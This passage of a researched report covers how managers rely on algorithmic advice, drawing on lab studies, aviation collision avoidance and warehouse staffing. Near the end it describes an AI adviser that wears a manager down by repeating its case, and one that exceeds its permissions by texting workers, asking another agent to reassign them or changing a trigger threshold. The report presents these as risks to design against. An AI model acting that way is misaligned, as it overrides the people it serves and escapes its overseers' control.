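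The timers in these experiments restarted for each decision, but in a warehouse or a shop, time spent on one decision delays all the later ones. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, included this delay in a laboratory task. Roughly 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*. They saw how a simulated customer had rated four jokes, then chose one of eight others to recommend. They could click to see the suggestion of an algorithm that searched a database of ratings.

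Participants earned money for jokes that customers liked and for serving customers quickly, with time spent in line included. Snyder and colleagues told participants in the instructions that a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average in the busy version. Someone who took 12 seconds per customer would serve 25 in a five-minute round while 37 or 38 arrived, leaving about a dozen in line at the end.

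People used the algorithm more when it was better and when they were busier. Their recommendations were better with a good algorithm than with none, and slightly worse with a poor one. But the advice made people faster only when the algorithm was good and they were busy, even though working faster would have benefited them in every version. In the other versions, deciding whether to use the suggestion took up the time they might have saved. When they did speed up, they worked especially fast in later rounds, as they increasingly accepted the algorithm's choice by default.

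A staffing tool bought to save managers time may therefore not do so. A manager who doubts a proposal and checks it does more work than one who never received it. She saves time once she accepts proposals without much thought, but then she is no longer checking them. So Keppler advises companies to decide whether they want an algorithm mainly for speed or for accuracy.

These studies provide stronger evidence that people accept advice quickly than that any particular remedy works. Most participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for less than an hour. The advisers were simulations, classifiers and recommendation algorithms. The only language model among the advisers described here wrote explanations for verdicts it had not reached itself.

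### Collision avoidance in the air

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners gives advice on an even shorter deadline. It uses fixed rules to track nearby aircraft by their radio transponders. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first warns the crew. If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", such as an instruction to climb, usually less than 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. Its designers assumed that pilots would begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. In its original form, TCAS only recommends the manoeuvre, and the pilots have to fly it themselves.

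When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The advice works best if both crews follow it. If one crew does the opposite while the other complies, both aircraft climb or both descend, which can make the correct response dangerous.

On 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying passengers and a DHL Boeing 757 carrying freight were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The only air traffic controller on duty for the area was working at two screens and noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, issued an advisory to climb, while the Boeing's issued one to descend. Both crews descended, the Tupolev's following the controller and the Boeing's following TCAS.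 The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

The Tupolev's crew had a few seconds to choose between the controller's instruction and the TCAS advisory, and the controller didn't know what the advisory was. In their 2004 report, the German accident investigators cited the crew's continued descent and the controller's late reaction among the immediate causes. They also found that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The same conflict had already arisen in a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, when one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb.

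In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, made explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the pilot reports the advisory, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

Even when the rule is clear, pilots don't always follow collision-avoidance instructions. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes radar monitoring around Boston that compared pilots' responses with what the system's designers had assumed. Only about one response in eight was as prompt and vigorous as the designers had assumed. Most of the others were in the right direction but too slow or too weak, and about a quarter of all responses were in the opposite direction.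 Some of those pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe. The figures are old and come from one area, so they don't show how pilots respond today.

From 2009, starting with the A380, Airbus offered another solution, an option that lets the autopilot fly the advisory while the pilots monitor it and can take over at any moment. This removes the delay and the risk of a startled pilot pulling too hard. It also gives the system authority to act in one narrow situation.

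A staffing tool does not warrant the obedience that pilots owe to TCAS. Collision avoidance has one goal that everyone shares, its inputs are few and measurable, and engineers tested its rules on huge numbers of simulated encounters. Pilots also rarely see resolution advisories, whereas the shift manager receives 1,200 proposals a day. However, the practice of deciding before an emergency who will prevail does carry over.

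### Deciding the rule before the rush

Warehouse managers can write their own rules in advance, when they have time to argue about them. One rule might be that the manager makes any proposed move of one or two people without further checks if at least eight stay in packing. Another might be that she refuses all moves out of packing in the 20 minutes before a lorry leaves. She then spends her limited time on the proposals that neither rule covers. The analyst can first test the rules on last month's log to see how many proposals they would settle and how many known mistakes they would let through.

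The rules should also specify who decides when instructions conflict. If the tool recommends sending three packers to sorting and the dock supervisor asks for the same three, the manager and the supervisor both need to know whose decision is final. Like pilots, managers also need explicit permission to depart from the rules when safety requires it.

Refusing an AI's recommendation should take no more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. A manager with six seconds to decide has even less time for an extra step.

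Rules alone can't make 1,200 proposals manageable for one person, so the company also has to reduce the number. If the tool showed the manager the four most valuable moves every half hour, she would get 80 in a shift. The same two hours of attention would allow 90 seconds for each instead of six, and she could arrange several moves in one trip across the floor. She would also have time between batches to note her own plan before seeing the tool's. Urgent proposals would need a separate channel, which would have to be used rarely because frequent interruptions would defeat the purpose of batching.

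Waiting has a cost, which the company can estimate. Suppose the tool held back each proposal until the same need had appeared in three recalculations in a row, over six minutes. By the earlier arithmetic, with a four-minute walk each way, moving a packer at once gains 12 minutes of work in a 20-minute lull and loses two in a six-minute lull. Waiting six minutes reduces the gain in the long lull to six minutes but avoids the loss in the short one. If a share s of lulls are short and the rest are long, moving at once is better when

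12(1 − s) − 2s > 6(1 − s),

which is true if s is below 75%. That ignores the manager's attention. If each proposal also takes three minutes of her time, and her minutes count the same as a packer's, waiting becomes the better choice once more than about 55% of lulls are short.

### When nobody answers

TCAS continues to advise a pilot who ignores it. It can strengthen its advice, for example from "climb" to "increase climb", or reverse it if the other aircraft manoeuvres the wrong way. After the Überlingen collision, engineers improved the reversal logic for cases in which one crew does not comply. They had to design the software on the assumption that some crews would not respond.

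When a staffing tool can only recommend, nobody is reassigned if the manager doesn't answer. Leaving everybody in place is also a decision, and on some evenings it will be the wrong one. For each type of proposal, the company should set an expiry time based on how quickly conditions change. A new proposal should replace any older one about the same people so that the manager never acts on outdated advice. If missing a proposal could cause serious harm, for example by leaving a blocked conveyor unattended, the proposal should go to a second named person when the first doesn't respond. A system with authority to act could instead carry out a proposal if nobody vetoes it within a set time, but that is a much larger step.

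Unanswered proposals also distort the record of human review. Suppose the log for one shift looks like this, after an analyst has established which proposals were wrong:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Refused | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Unanswered | 640 | 160 | 800 |

The manager answered 80 of the 240 wrong proposals and refused 20 of them, or 25%. She also refused 25% of the right proposals she answered, so her answers did no better than chance. If the company counts silence as refusal, 180 of the 240 wrong proposals were refused, and the catch rate looks like 75%. Adherence also depends on how silence is counted, since she accepted 25% of everything the tool proposed but 75% of what she answered.

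The log should therefore record "no answer" separately and note whether she opened the proposal. If most of the unanswered proposals come between six and eight in the evening, the company should find out what else she has to do in those hours before asking her to pay more attention.

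## Choosing what to recommend and how to show it

A shift manager who receives 80 proposals in a shift instead of 1,200 has time to consider each one, but the tool's designers still have to choose which moves to propose. Managers follow only some of the advice, and the plan that would ship the most parcels if followed exactly can do harm when a manager carries out only half of it.

### The Alibaba packing experiment

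In Alibaba's warehouses, software tells workers which box to use for each order and in what sequence to pack the items, so as to waste as little space as possible. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions on 5.8% of packages, and that the departures slowed packing.

Some of the workers knew that certain items fold or compress, which the software did not account for, so they could fit an order into a smaller box than the one it recommended. Other workers found the recommendation too hard to carry out. If the items fit in only one exact arrangement, a person packing by hand may give up and take a larger box. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, gives orders with many items or unusual shapes as examples.

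The software could make better use of small boxes if it had data on which items fold. To address the instructions that were too hard to follow, Sun and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict which orders workers would move to a larger box. The new algorithm recommended a larger box for those orders from the start.

They then randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. The trial ran from 27 August to 9 September 2018 and covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), a separate abstract of the same paper. On the orders that the new algorithm targeted, workers switched to a larger box than recommended at a rate of 23.8%, compared with 29.5% under the old algorithm. The new algorithm also cut average packing time for those orders by 4.5%.

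The drop in packing time is better evidence of success than the drop in switching. Some of the drop in switching was inevitable, because workers who want the larger box no longer have to override the recommendation to get it. Any company could reach perfect adherence by recommending whatever its staff would do anyway, but packing time falls only if the new advice makes the work easier. Miller reports that the new algorithm may use more cardboard but could save Alibaba over $2.6 million a year.

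Whether such a change pays depends on how well the software predicts overrides. Suppose a worker who starts with too small a box wastes 30 cents' worth of time before switching, and the larger box costs 10 cents more. If she would have switched anyway, recommending the larger box saves 30 cents. If she would have managed with the smaller one, it wastes 10. With p as the probability that she would have switched, the change pays when

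p × 30 > (1 − p) × 10,

which is true if p is above 25%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that Alibaba's new algorithm targeted orders with more than a 50% chance of an override. Under the old algorithm, however, workers switched to a larger box on only 29.5% of those orders. A company that uses a threshold like this should compare the predicted probabilities with what its operators do.

In the staffing example, a proposal to move three packers may be impractical, like the box that is too tight. If managers usually send two because the third is halfway through a pallet, the tool could propose two. But the company shouldn't adjust the tool's advice to fit refusals that only protect a manager's own area.

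### Planning for partial adherence

Choosing a box is a single decision, whereas a staffing plan may have several steps that depend on each other. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet include adherence in the calculation of what to recommend. In their model,

policy carried out = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × current practice.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Adherence, θ (theta), is the probability that the operator follows the tool's recommendation in a given situation. If θ is 0.6, she has a 60% chance of following each recommendation, and otherwise does what she would have done without the tool. The designer looks for the recommendation policy that gives the best results at that level of adherence.

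Suppose the tool recommends moving three packers to sorting at six and three people from sorting to packing at eight. Output under the manager's usual plan is 100.

| What the manager carries out | Output | Probability if θ is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both moves | 120 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| Only the move at six | 70 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| Only the move at eight | 90 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| Neither | 100 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

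Average output is 0.36 × 120 + 0.24 × 70 + 0.24 × 90 + 0.16 × 100 = 97.6, so the warehouse would do better without the advice. For any level of adherence, the average is

100 − 40θ + 60θ².

It falls to about 93 when the manager follows a third of the advice, and it doesn't get back to 100 until she follows two thirds.

Suppose the tool could instead propose a single move that raises output to 108. At 60% adherence, average output is 0.6 × 108 + 0.4 × 100 = 104.8. The two-move plan would produce more if always followed in full, but the single move is the better recommendation unless adherence is above 80%.

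Partial adherence does more harm in an example from Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's paper. The recommended plan is slightly better than current practice, but it leads to a situation the operator doesn't normally face, as when a doctor prescribes a new treatment and then has to manage it. If she falls back on her usual habits, the results are bad. With one set of parameter values, a doctor who follows the advice less than 95% of the time does worse than one who ignores it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also give an example in which mixing the recommended plan with current practice does better than either alone, so partial adherence isn't always harmful.

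A proof shows that the designer doesn't need to know exactly why operators refuse. The best recommendation is the same whether refusals are independent from one step to the next or fall where they do the most damage, as long as adherence in each situation is at least θ. The proof doesn't cover operators who decide at random, at the start of an evening, whether to follow the whole plan or none of it.

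That exception matters for the two-move plan. If managers follow the whole plan on 60% of evenings and ignore it on the rest, average output is 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 100 = 112. Adherence is still 60%, but the two-move plan is now better than the single move, so two warehouses with the same adherence can need different advice.

The analyst can tell them apart by counting the evenings when managers made both moves. If managers make each move 60% of the time, and b is the share of evenings when they make both, average output is 76 + 60b. The two-move plan beats the usual one if b is above 40%, and beats the single move if b is above 48%.

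The company can also try to raise b. When the manager sends the packers to sorting at six, she could tell them and the head of sorting that three people will go to packing at eight. Then nobody has to notice and accept another proposal during the busiest part of the evening. If she doubts that sorting can release the three people, she should refuse the whole plan at six.

Smaller changes may also be easier to follow. In a 2021 study cited by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, Bastani and colleagues computed "tips", small changes to what workers already did, and tested them in a controlled experiment. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet object only to the assumption, common in this kind of work, that people will always follow simple advice.

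The number of recommendations also affects how often people follow them. Most of the Zara managers who received price recommendations were more likely to depart from them when they had too many to check, according to IESE Business School. Managers followed the recommendations more often when the company gave them feedback on their revenue that was easier to interpret, and the increase was largest among those who had overridden the system most often.

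### When reasons persuade more than they inform

Designers often add a reason to a recommendation in the hope that the operator will check it. If the tool proposes moving three packers because "sorting has 420 parcels waiting", and the operator can see that sorting is almost empty, she knows the count is wrong. But she may take the presence of a reason as a sign that the tool is competent and accept the proposal without checking.

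In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested with 1,626 participants whether giving reasons for a recommendation helps. Some participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. Others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The recommendations came from an early language model trained to pick answers, not to write. The researchers chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as an average participant, so that people could gain by working out when to trust it.

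Some participants saw the model's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the model. For the LSAT questions, it was a one- or two-sentence argument a researcher had written for the recommended answer, even when that answer was wrong.

On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the model got 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and its confidence got 89%, and those who also saw an explanation got 88%. Adding explanations did not clearly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. Explanations tended to help when the model was right, but on the beer reviews and LSAT questions they led people to accept more of its mistakes. On the book reviews they appeared to help even when the model was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes there on their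 own.

Participants spent about 17 seconds on each review and a minute on each LSAT question. A 20-word reason takes around five seconds to read, so reading one for each of 80 proposals would take about seven minutes. Checking whether the reasons are true takes longer, and a manager who reads a reason without checking it may be worse off than if she had never read it.

### When staff argue with a tool they understand

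Making recommendations easy to understand can also lead to worse decisions. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment at Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. Staff who decide how many of each product to send to each shop received recommendations from two algorithms that performed about equally well, only one of which was easy to understand. When staff felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more of the advice from the algorithm they couldn't understand, and their results were better.

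Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes two algorithms, a simple one that took a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales and another that used machine learning on 16 weeks of sales, along with promotions and holidays. When the simple one recommended something surprising, staff made up a story about why it had gone wrong and overruled it. Shops then ran out of stock more often and sold less. DeStefano and colleagues call this second-guessing "overconfident troubleshooting", because staff believed they understood the causes of sales better than they did.

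The experiment doesn't prove that hiding a tool's workings improves decisions. Staff knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning tool, and this may have persuaded them as much as its complexity did. The account of their motives comes from 31 interviews with 14 employees. Staff who accept more advice from a tool they can't question will also accept more of its mistakes if it gets worse.

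Explanations raised acceptance in Bansal's experiment, but a transparent method lowered it at Tapestry. The two findings may be compatible because the participants saw different things. A highlighted phrase or a short argument gives only reasons to accept a recommendation. A three-week average shows experienced staff the whole method, and they may find fault with it even when the result is right. A shift manager would probably also find fault with the forecasting formula if her screen showed it.

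Many operators may not look at explanations. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts how cancer patients will respond to treatment and shows the most similar past patients. The people who had helped build the system loved this feature, but other users did not use it or see its value. This is one team's experience rather than an experiment, but it is a good reason to test a screen on managers who did not help design it.

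### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now write a fluent reason for any recommendation, so one-sided arguments take little effort to produce. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people given long written explanations tended to believe plausible ones without closely checking their facts or logic.

Some newer results are more encouraging. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also used LSAT questions, and compared four kinds of help.

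| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Gave the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on about 60% of the questions. Participants who accepted every answer would have scored 60%, and only the group given the language model's explanations did better. Those explanations helped people both accept right advice and reject wrong advice, which Bansal's did not. More than half of the AI's mistakes still led to a wrong answer. The reported statistics suggest that fewer than 100 people took part, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

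One possible reason for the difference is that a written argument for a wrong answer sometimes contains clues that the answer is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who used a language model to answer questions relied less on its wrong answers when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or absent. This protection could weaken if better models write more consistent explanations.

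The same study found that when the model cited sources, people relied more on its right answers and less on its wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on right answers by more, but sources were better at helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, and gave them something to check. In a warehouse, the nearest thing to a source is the data behind the proposal. A manager learns more from "Sorting: 420 parcels waiting at 18:04, scanner 3 offline since 17:50" than from a well-written paragraph about rising demand, because she can see the queue and knows how many parcels pass scanner 3.

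### Confidence

A confidence figure helps an operator decide where to spend her time, but only if the tool is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the proposals it marks as 80% certain are right. The model Bansal and colleagues used was badly calibrated at first, so they used a separate set of reviews to correct its confidence figures before showing them to anyone.

After the correction, the figures were informative. For both beers and books, the researchers split the 50 reviews into higher-confidence and lower-confidence halves.

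| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More confident half | 24 | 1 |
| Less confident half | 18 | 7 |

Somebody with time to check only half of the reviews could have covered seven of the eight mistakes by choosing the less confident half, compared with about four by choosing at random. They would have missed the eighth because this method leads people to skip the mistakes the tool is confident about. In the staffing example, this will happen whenever the problem is a fact the tool doesn't have, such as a spill blocking the way to sorting.

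The evidence is mixed on whether people use such figures well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites several studies in which information about a model's uncertainty helped people spot unreliable advice or made them rely less on wrong advice. But in the newer LSAT experiment, showing probabilities made people less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve their accuracy. A percentage can make the manager more careful, but it doesn't show her what might be wrong with the recommendation.

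A better display might show why the AI is uncertain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* separates explanations of an AI's verdict from explanations of its uncertainty. A manager reviewing a staffing proposal can do little with "70% certain," but if the display reads "unsure because two deliveries are late," she knows to check the dock. Reading the reason takes a few seconds and may save her from checking things that aren't in doubt.

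Companies should also be careful about advertising a tool's past success. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), having been helpful earlier made a language model adviser more persuasive, but not a human one. True claims also had a clearer advantage over false ones when a person made them. A line such as "right 95% of the time this month" may therefore make the manager more willing to accept tonight's mistake. Showing how accurate the forecast has been under tonight's conditions is more useful, particularly if it does badly in them.

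### Alternatives

Showing the best alternative next to the proposal may stop the operator from looking only for evidence that supports the proposal. Bansal and colleagues tried this by highlighting the words that supported each answer, so that a reader who saw the positive opening of a review would also see its negative ending. In a pilot with beer reviews, this made participants less likely to accept wrong advice, but it also reduced the benefit of correct advice. In the main experiment, it made no clear difference to overall accuracy compared with explaining only the recommended answer, and fewer participants said the explanations had helped them.

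The researchers also tried giving both sides only when the model's confidence was below a threshold. People then agreed with the model less often when it was unsure, as intended. But doubting a recommendation doesn't supply the right answer, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw versions of these explanations written by a researcher said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The first group was no more accurate, so a company shouldn't choose a display because its staff say they like it.

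The shift manager may get more from an alternative than these participants did. When a review can be judged only one of two ways, the alternative is obvious, but a staffing proposal has many alternatives. She can see from "Moving two people would get 30 more parcels out on time, and moving three would get 40" that the third person adds only ten. If she has a good reason to keep him, she can send two without rejecting the forecast. Having the choice also gives her some of the control that made forecasters more willing to use an algorithm they could adjust.

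Each extra option takes time to read and compare, so one is probably enough. The options should differ in a way that matters. If Anna and Ben can sort equally well, listing "move Anna" and "move Ben" as separate options only adds work, and the manager is better placed to choose between them anyway.

### Making people think first

A more forceful approach is to make the operator think before she can accept a recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

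Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image, or click a button if they wanted to see the suggestion. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | With an extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
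| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

With the extra steps, people followed fewer wrong suggestions. But they still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had never seen the suggestion, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, a gain of 19 percentage points on those meals should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. It rose by only one, so people with the extra step probably made less use of the AI when it was right. By rough calculation, their accuracy on the meals the AI got right was 67%, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once.

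If wrongly accepting advice and wrongly refusing it are counted as equally bad, Buçinca's participants gained almost nothing from the extra step. The step is worthwhile if accepting bad advice is much worse than refusing good advice, as it would be for a proposal that could leave a loading dock without a trained supervisor.

The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, the extra steps raised the share who got both the ingredient and the substitute right from 2% to 11% among participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking the most. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance. People rated the system as more complex with the extra steps. Those who liked or trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

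The three extra steps did not differ clearly in their effects, but they take different amounts of time. A 30-second wait on each of 80 proposals would take 40 minutes of a shift, and on 1,200 proposals it would take the whole ten-hour shift. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, answering first added 14 seconds per puzzle under time pressure, which would come to about 19 minutes over 80 proposals. A button takes almost no time, but a busy manager may never press it, or may press it every time out of habit.

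Confidence figures could reduce the time this takes. If the manager had to give her own answer on only the half of the proposals with the lowest confidence figures, she would spend about nine minutes on it instead of 19. In Bansal's experiment, that half of the reviews contained seven of the eight mistakes. None of these experiments tested using confidence figures to choose when to require a person's own answer, so a company would have to try it.

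Her answer can also improve the recommendation. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi ran a field experiment at a business that stocks drinks vending machines. Workers were reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice about which products to stock, but more willing once it took their own forecasts into account. This may be partly because the advice moved closer to what they would have done anyway, as it did for Alibaba's packers. In the warehouse, the tool could ask the manager at five o'clock how many parcels she expects by eight and combine her figure with its own. The company should keep both original forecasts so that the analyst can later see which was more accurate and how much weight the manager's deserves.

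### A sample recommendation card

The card below is for a manager who receives a few proposals every half hour. All the figures are invented.

| Part of the card | What the manager sees at 18:06 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The floor now | Sorting: 420 parcels waiting, up from 250 at 17:45. Packing: 11 people. Next lorry: 18:50. Scanner 3 offline since 17:50. | Lets her compare the data with what she can see |
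| The proposal | Send three packers to sorting now. Send three people from sorting to packing at 20:00. | Treats both moves as one decision |
| The effect | 40 more parcels out on time, after allowing for walking. Leaves eight in packing. | States the gain and the cost |
| The alternative | Send two: 30 more parcels out on time. Leaves nine in packing. | Shows what the third person adds |
| The forecast's record | Within 10% on 17 of the last 20 similar evenings | Describes tonight's conditions, not the tool's general reputation |
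| The main doubt | Scanner 3 may be hiding part of the queue. The tool doesn't know who is in the middle of a pallet. | Tells her what to check |
| Her decision | Three / two / another number / none. Expires at 18:12. | Makes each answer one tap |

The card shows the state of the floor first so that the manager can form a view before she reads the proposal. For proposals in the less confident half, it would show only that line and the question "How many people would you move?" until she entered a number. Urgent proposals would skip this step.

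The forecast's record shows only how accurate the forecast has been. To claim that "85% of our recommendations are right," the company would need evidence from the lotteries or time blocks described earlier. If it has that evidence, it could also show how often moves like this one helped.

The last line only records the manager's choice, and tapping "three" must not redirect anybody's scanner. She may still change her mind when she gets to packing, so the log should record her tap as her intention and take the final number from where people worked afterwards.

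The card contains about 100 words, which take roughly 25 seconds to read. She has 90 seconds for each proposal, so that leaves only about a minute to look at the queue or call the dock. If trials show that managers read only the proposal and tap "three", the designers should shorten the card before adding anything. They could remove one line at a time on randomly chosen shifts, and keep only the lines that help managers reject more wrong proposals without rejecting more right ones.

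## How an AI adviser should behave when it may not act

The recommendation card shows the manager fixed text and records her answer. An adviser built on a language model can also discuss the proposal with her. She can ask why it proposed three packers instead of two, or tell it something local that it doesn't know, such as that scanner 3 is broken, and ask for a new estimate. But it can also argue when she refuses, make a weak forecast sound strong, or agree with her when she is wrong. If its developers have connected it to other software, it may be able to make the move itself.

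### Project Eluna

In October 2025 Amazon announced Project Eluna, an AI system for operations managers who have to watch dozens of dashboards. It combines live and past data from across a building to recommend actions. For example, a manager could ask it, "Where should we shift people to avoid a bottleneck?" Amazon planned to pilot it at a fulfilment centre in Tennessee over the 2025 holiday season, beginning with sorting. Amazon expected it to later help plan staff rotations that reduce physical strain and improve maintenance schedules.

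The announcements include no results from Tennessee. The nearest substitute is *Eluna* (Liu, Sreekar and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Amazon's own engineers about a language-model system of the same name. The paper doesn't identify the warehouse where the system is used, so it may not be the Tennessee pilot.

One of its jobs is to diagnose underperforming robotic conveyor stations by following a written procedure with 63 steps and branches. It has handled about 8,000 triggers and produced 3,435 process alerts and 1,078 maintenance tickets. Expert reviewers found that it followed the procedure correctly. They traced the remaining errors to gaps in the procedure and faulty incoming data. Liu and colleagues also mention a 300% speed-up in resolving problems, but only as early feedback, and they don't describe how anyone measured it.

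In its other job, the system acts as well as advises. Staff file tickets about stock that is expired, damaged or in need of an audit. The system reads each ticket, checks the inventory and submits the order to pick the items. A worker then only has to inspect them. Experienced staff reviewed 410 tickets from one day at one site and judged that the system had handled 94.4% of them correctly. By their figures, it sent about 345 tickets for picking, including about 11 that it should not have sent. The reviewers divided the tickets among themselves, so the study doesn't measure how often two of them would have disagreed.

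Amazon's announcement therefore describes Eluna as a system that only recommends, while part of the technical paper gives it authority to act. Which description applies depends on the tools that developers connect. In the system that Liu and colleagues describe, the model loads a package for each job, containing the procedure, data sources and available actions. A package for staffing advice could leave out the tool that reassigns people. An auditor should ask for the list of connected tools before relying on any description of the product.

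Neither the announcements nor the paper reports how often managers overrode Eluna, or what it did when they refused its recommendations. A company that buys or builds a similar adviser has to specify for itself how the adviser should respond to a refusal.

### Six rules for the adviser

An adviser should name the relevant facts it can't observe. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion system at Amazon that diagnoses alarms on a warehouse's outbound dock. Each of its automated checks returns "true", "false" or "no data", so a missing measurement can't pass for a normal one. The staffing adviser could similarly write "No reading from scanner 3 since 17:50", so the manager would know where to look, which she wouldn't learn from a standard warning that AI can make mistakes.

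The confidence an adviser expresses, in words or numbers, should match its record. If it called a jam "almost certain" 20 times in a month and 12 of those jams happened, it should have written "about 60%". A language model may describe the same evidence differently each time, so it is safer to have ordinary code calculate the probability and insert it into the message.

Kujanpää and colleagues found a similar benefit from taking routine calculations away from the model. When their agents wrote new code for every check, they sometimes used a similar but incorrect measurement, or reached the right conclusion and then passed on the wrong one. When the agents used fixed, tested code instead, the error rate on 1,500 past alarms fell from 1.7% to 0.8% with one model and from 2.8% to 1.8% with another.

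Urgent messages should give times instead of using alarming language. If the manager reads "Sorting will probably back up at 18:20. Packers need to leave by 18:16 to get there before then", she can work out how long she has to decide. If the adviser marks 30 proposals a shift as urgent when only three need a quick answer, she will learn to ignore the label on all of them.

When the manager refuses a proposal that the data support, the adviser should disagree once, because she may otherwise never learn that 420 parcels are waiting. If it keeps arguing, it may wear her down. Suppose she is right to refuse, but has a 10% chance of giving in each time the adviser repeats its case. After five repetitions, there is about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that she has given in, although she has learned nothing new. The adviser should raise the matter again only if the facts change, for example if the queue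 doubles.

When the manager overrides a recommendation, the adviser should stop arguing and plan around the decision, perhaps by working out which parcels to sort first if no extra people are coming. It shouldn't issue the same proposal three minutes later as if it were new. The log entry should also be neutral, such as "Manager kept three in packing; reason given: lorry early". Writing "manager ignored recommendation" assigns blame before anyone knows who was right.

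Finally, the adviser should not exceed its permissions, even indirectly. This limit is harder to define for a language model than for older software, because a language model can carry out a decision by sending a message. If the adviser texts three packers "Please go to sorting now", it has reassigned them, just as if it had redirected their scanners. The company therefore has to specify whom the adviser may write to and what it may ask of them. It also has to forbid workarounds, such as asking another AI agent to reassign workers or changing the threshold that triggers an automatic reassignment.

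The company should enforce these limits in the software, because instructions alone may not be enough. Liu and colleagues point out that even a capable model can stray from a prescribed procedure when the procedure is set out only in a loosely structured prompt.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two leading developers publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the company's general-access Claude models. OpenAI's equivalent is the *Model Spec*, and the table below describes its September 2025 version. Anthropic calls the business that deploys the model the "operator" and the person who talks to it the "user". In the warehouse, the shift manager is the user.

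| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Point out other problems without necessarily fixing them; hold unrequested actions to a higher standard than requested ones | Work within an agreed scope that covers permitted sub-goals, acceptable side effects and when to stop and ask |
| Disagreement | Voice concerns honestly; don't give vague answers to avoid controversy | Briefly point out a conflict with the person's wider goals; don't flatter |
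| The user's decision | Respect it on matters within the user's own purview | Respect it once the user has made it |

The documents agree on the main points. OpenAI's is more explicit about setting the limits of a task in advance, while Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules and explains its position through examples. In one, if a user asks Claude to fix a bug in a way Claude considers wrong, Claude may say so but should then try to fix it the user's way. In another, if Claude notices more bugs while fixing the first, it should mention them without assuming that it has to fix them. Similarly, if the staffing adviser notices a jam it hasn't been asked about, it should report the jam and leave the response to the manager.

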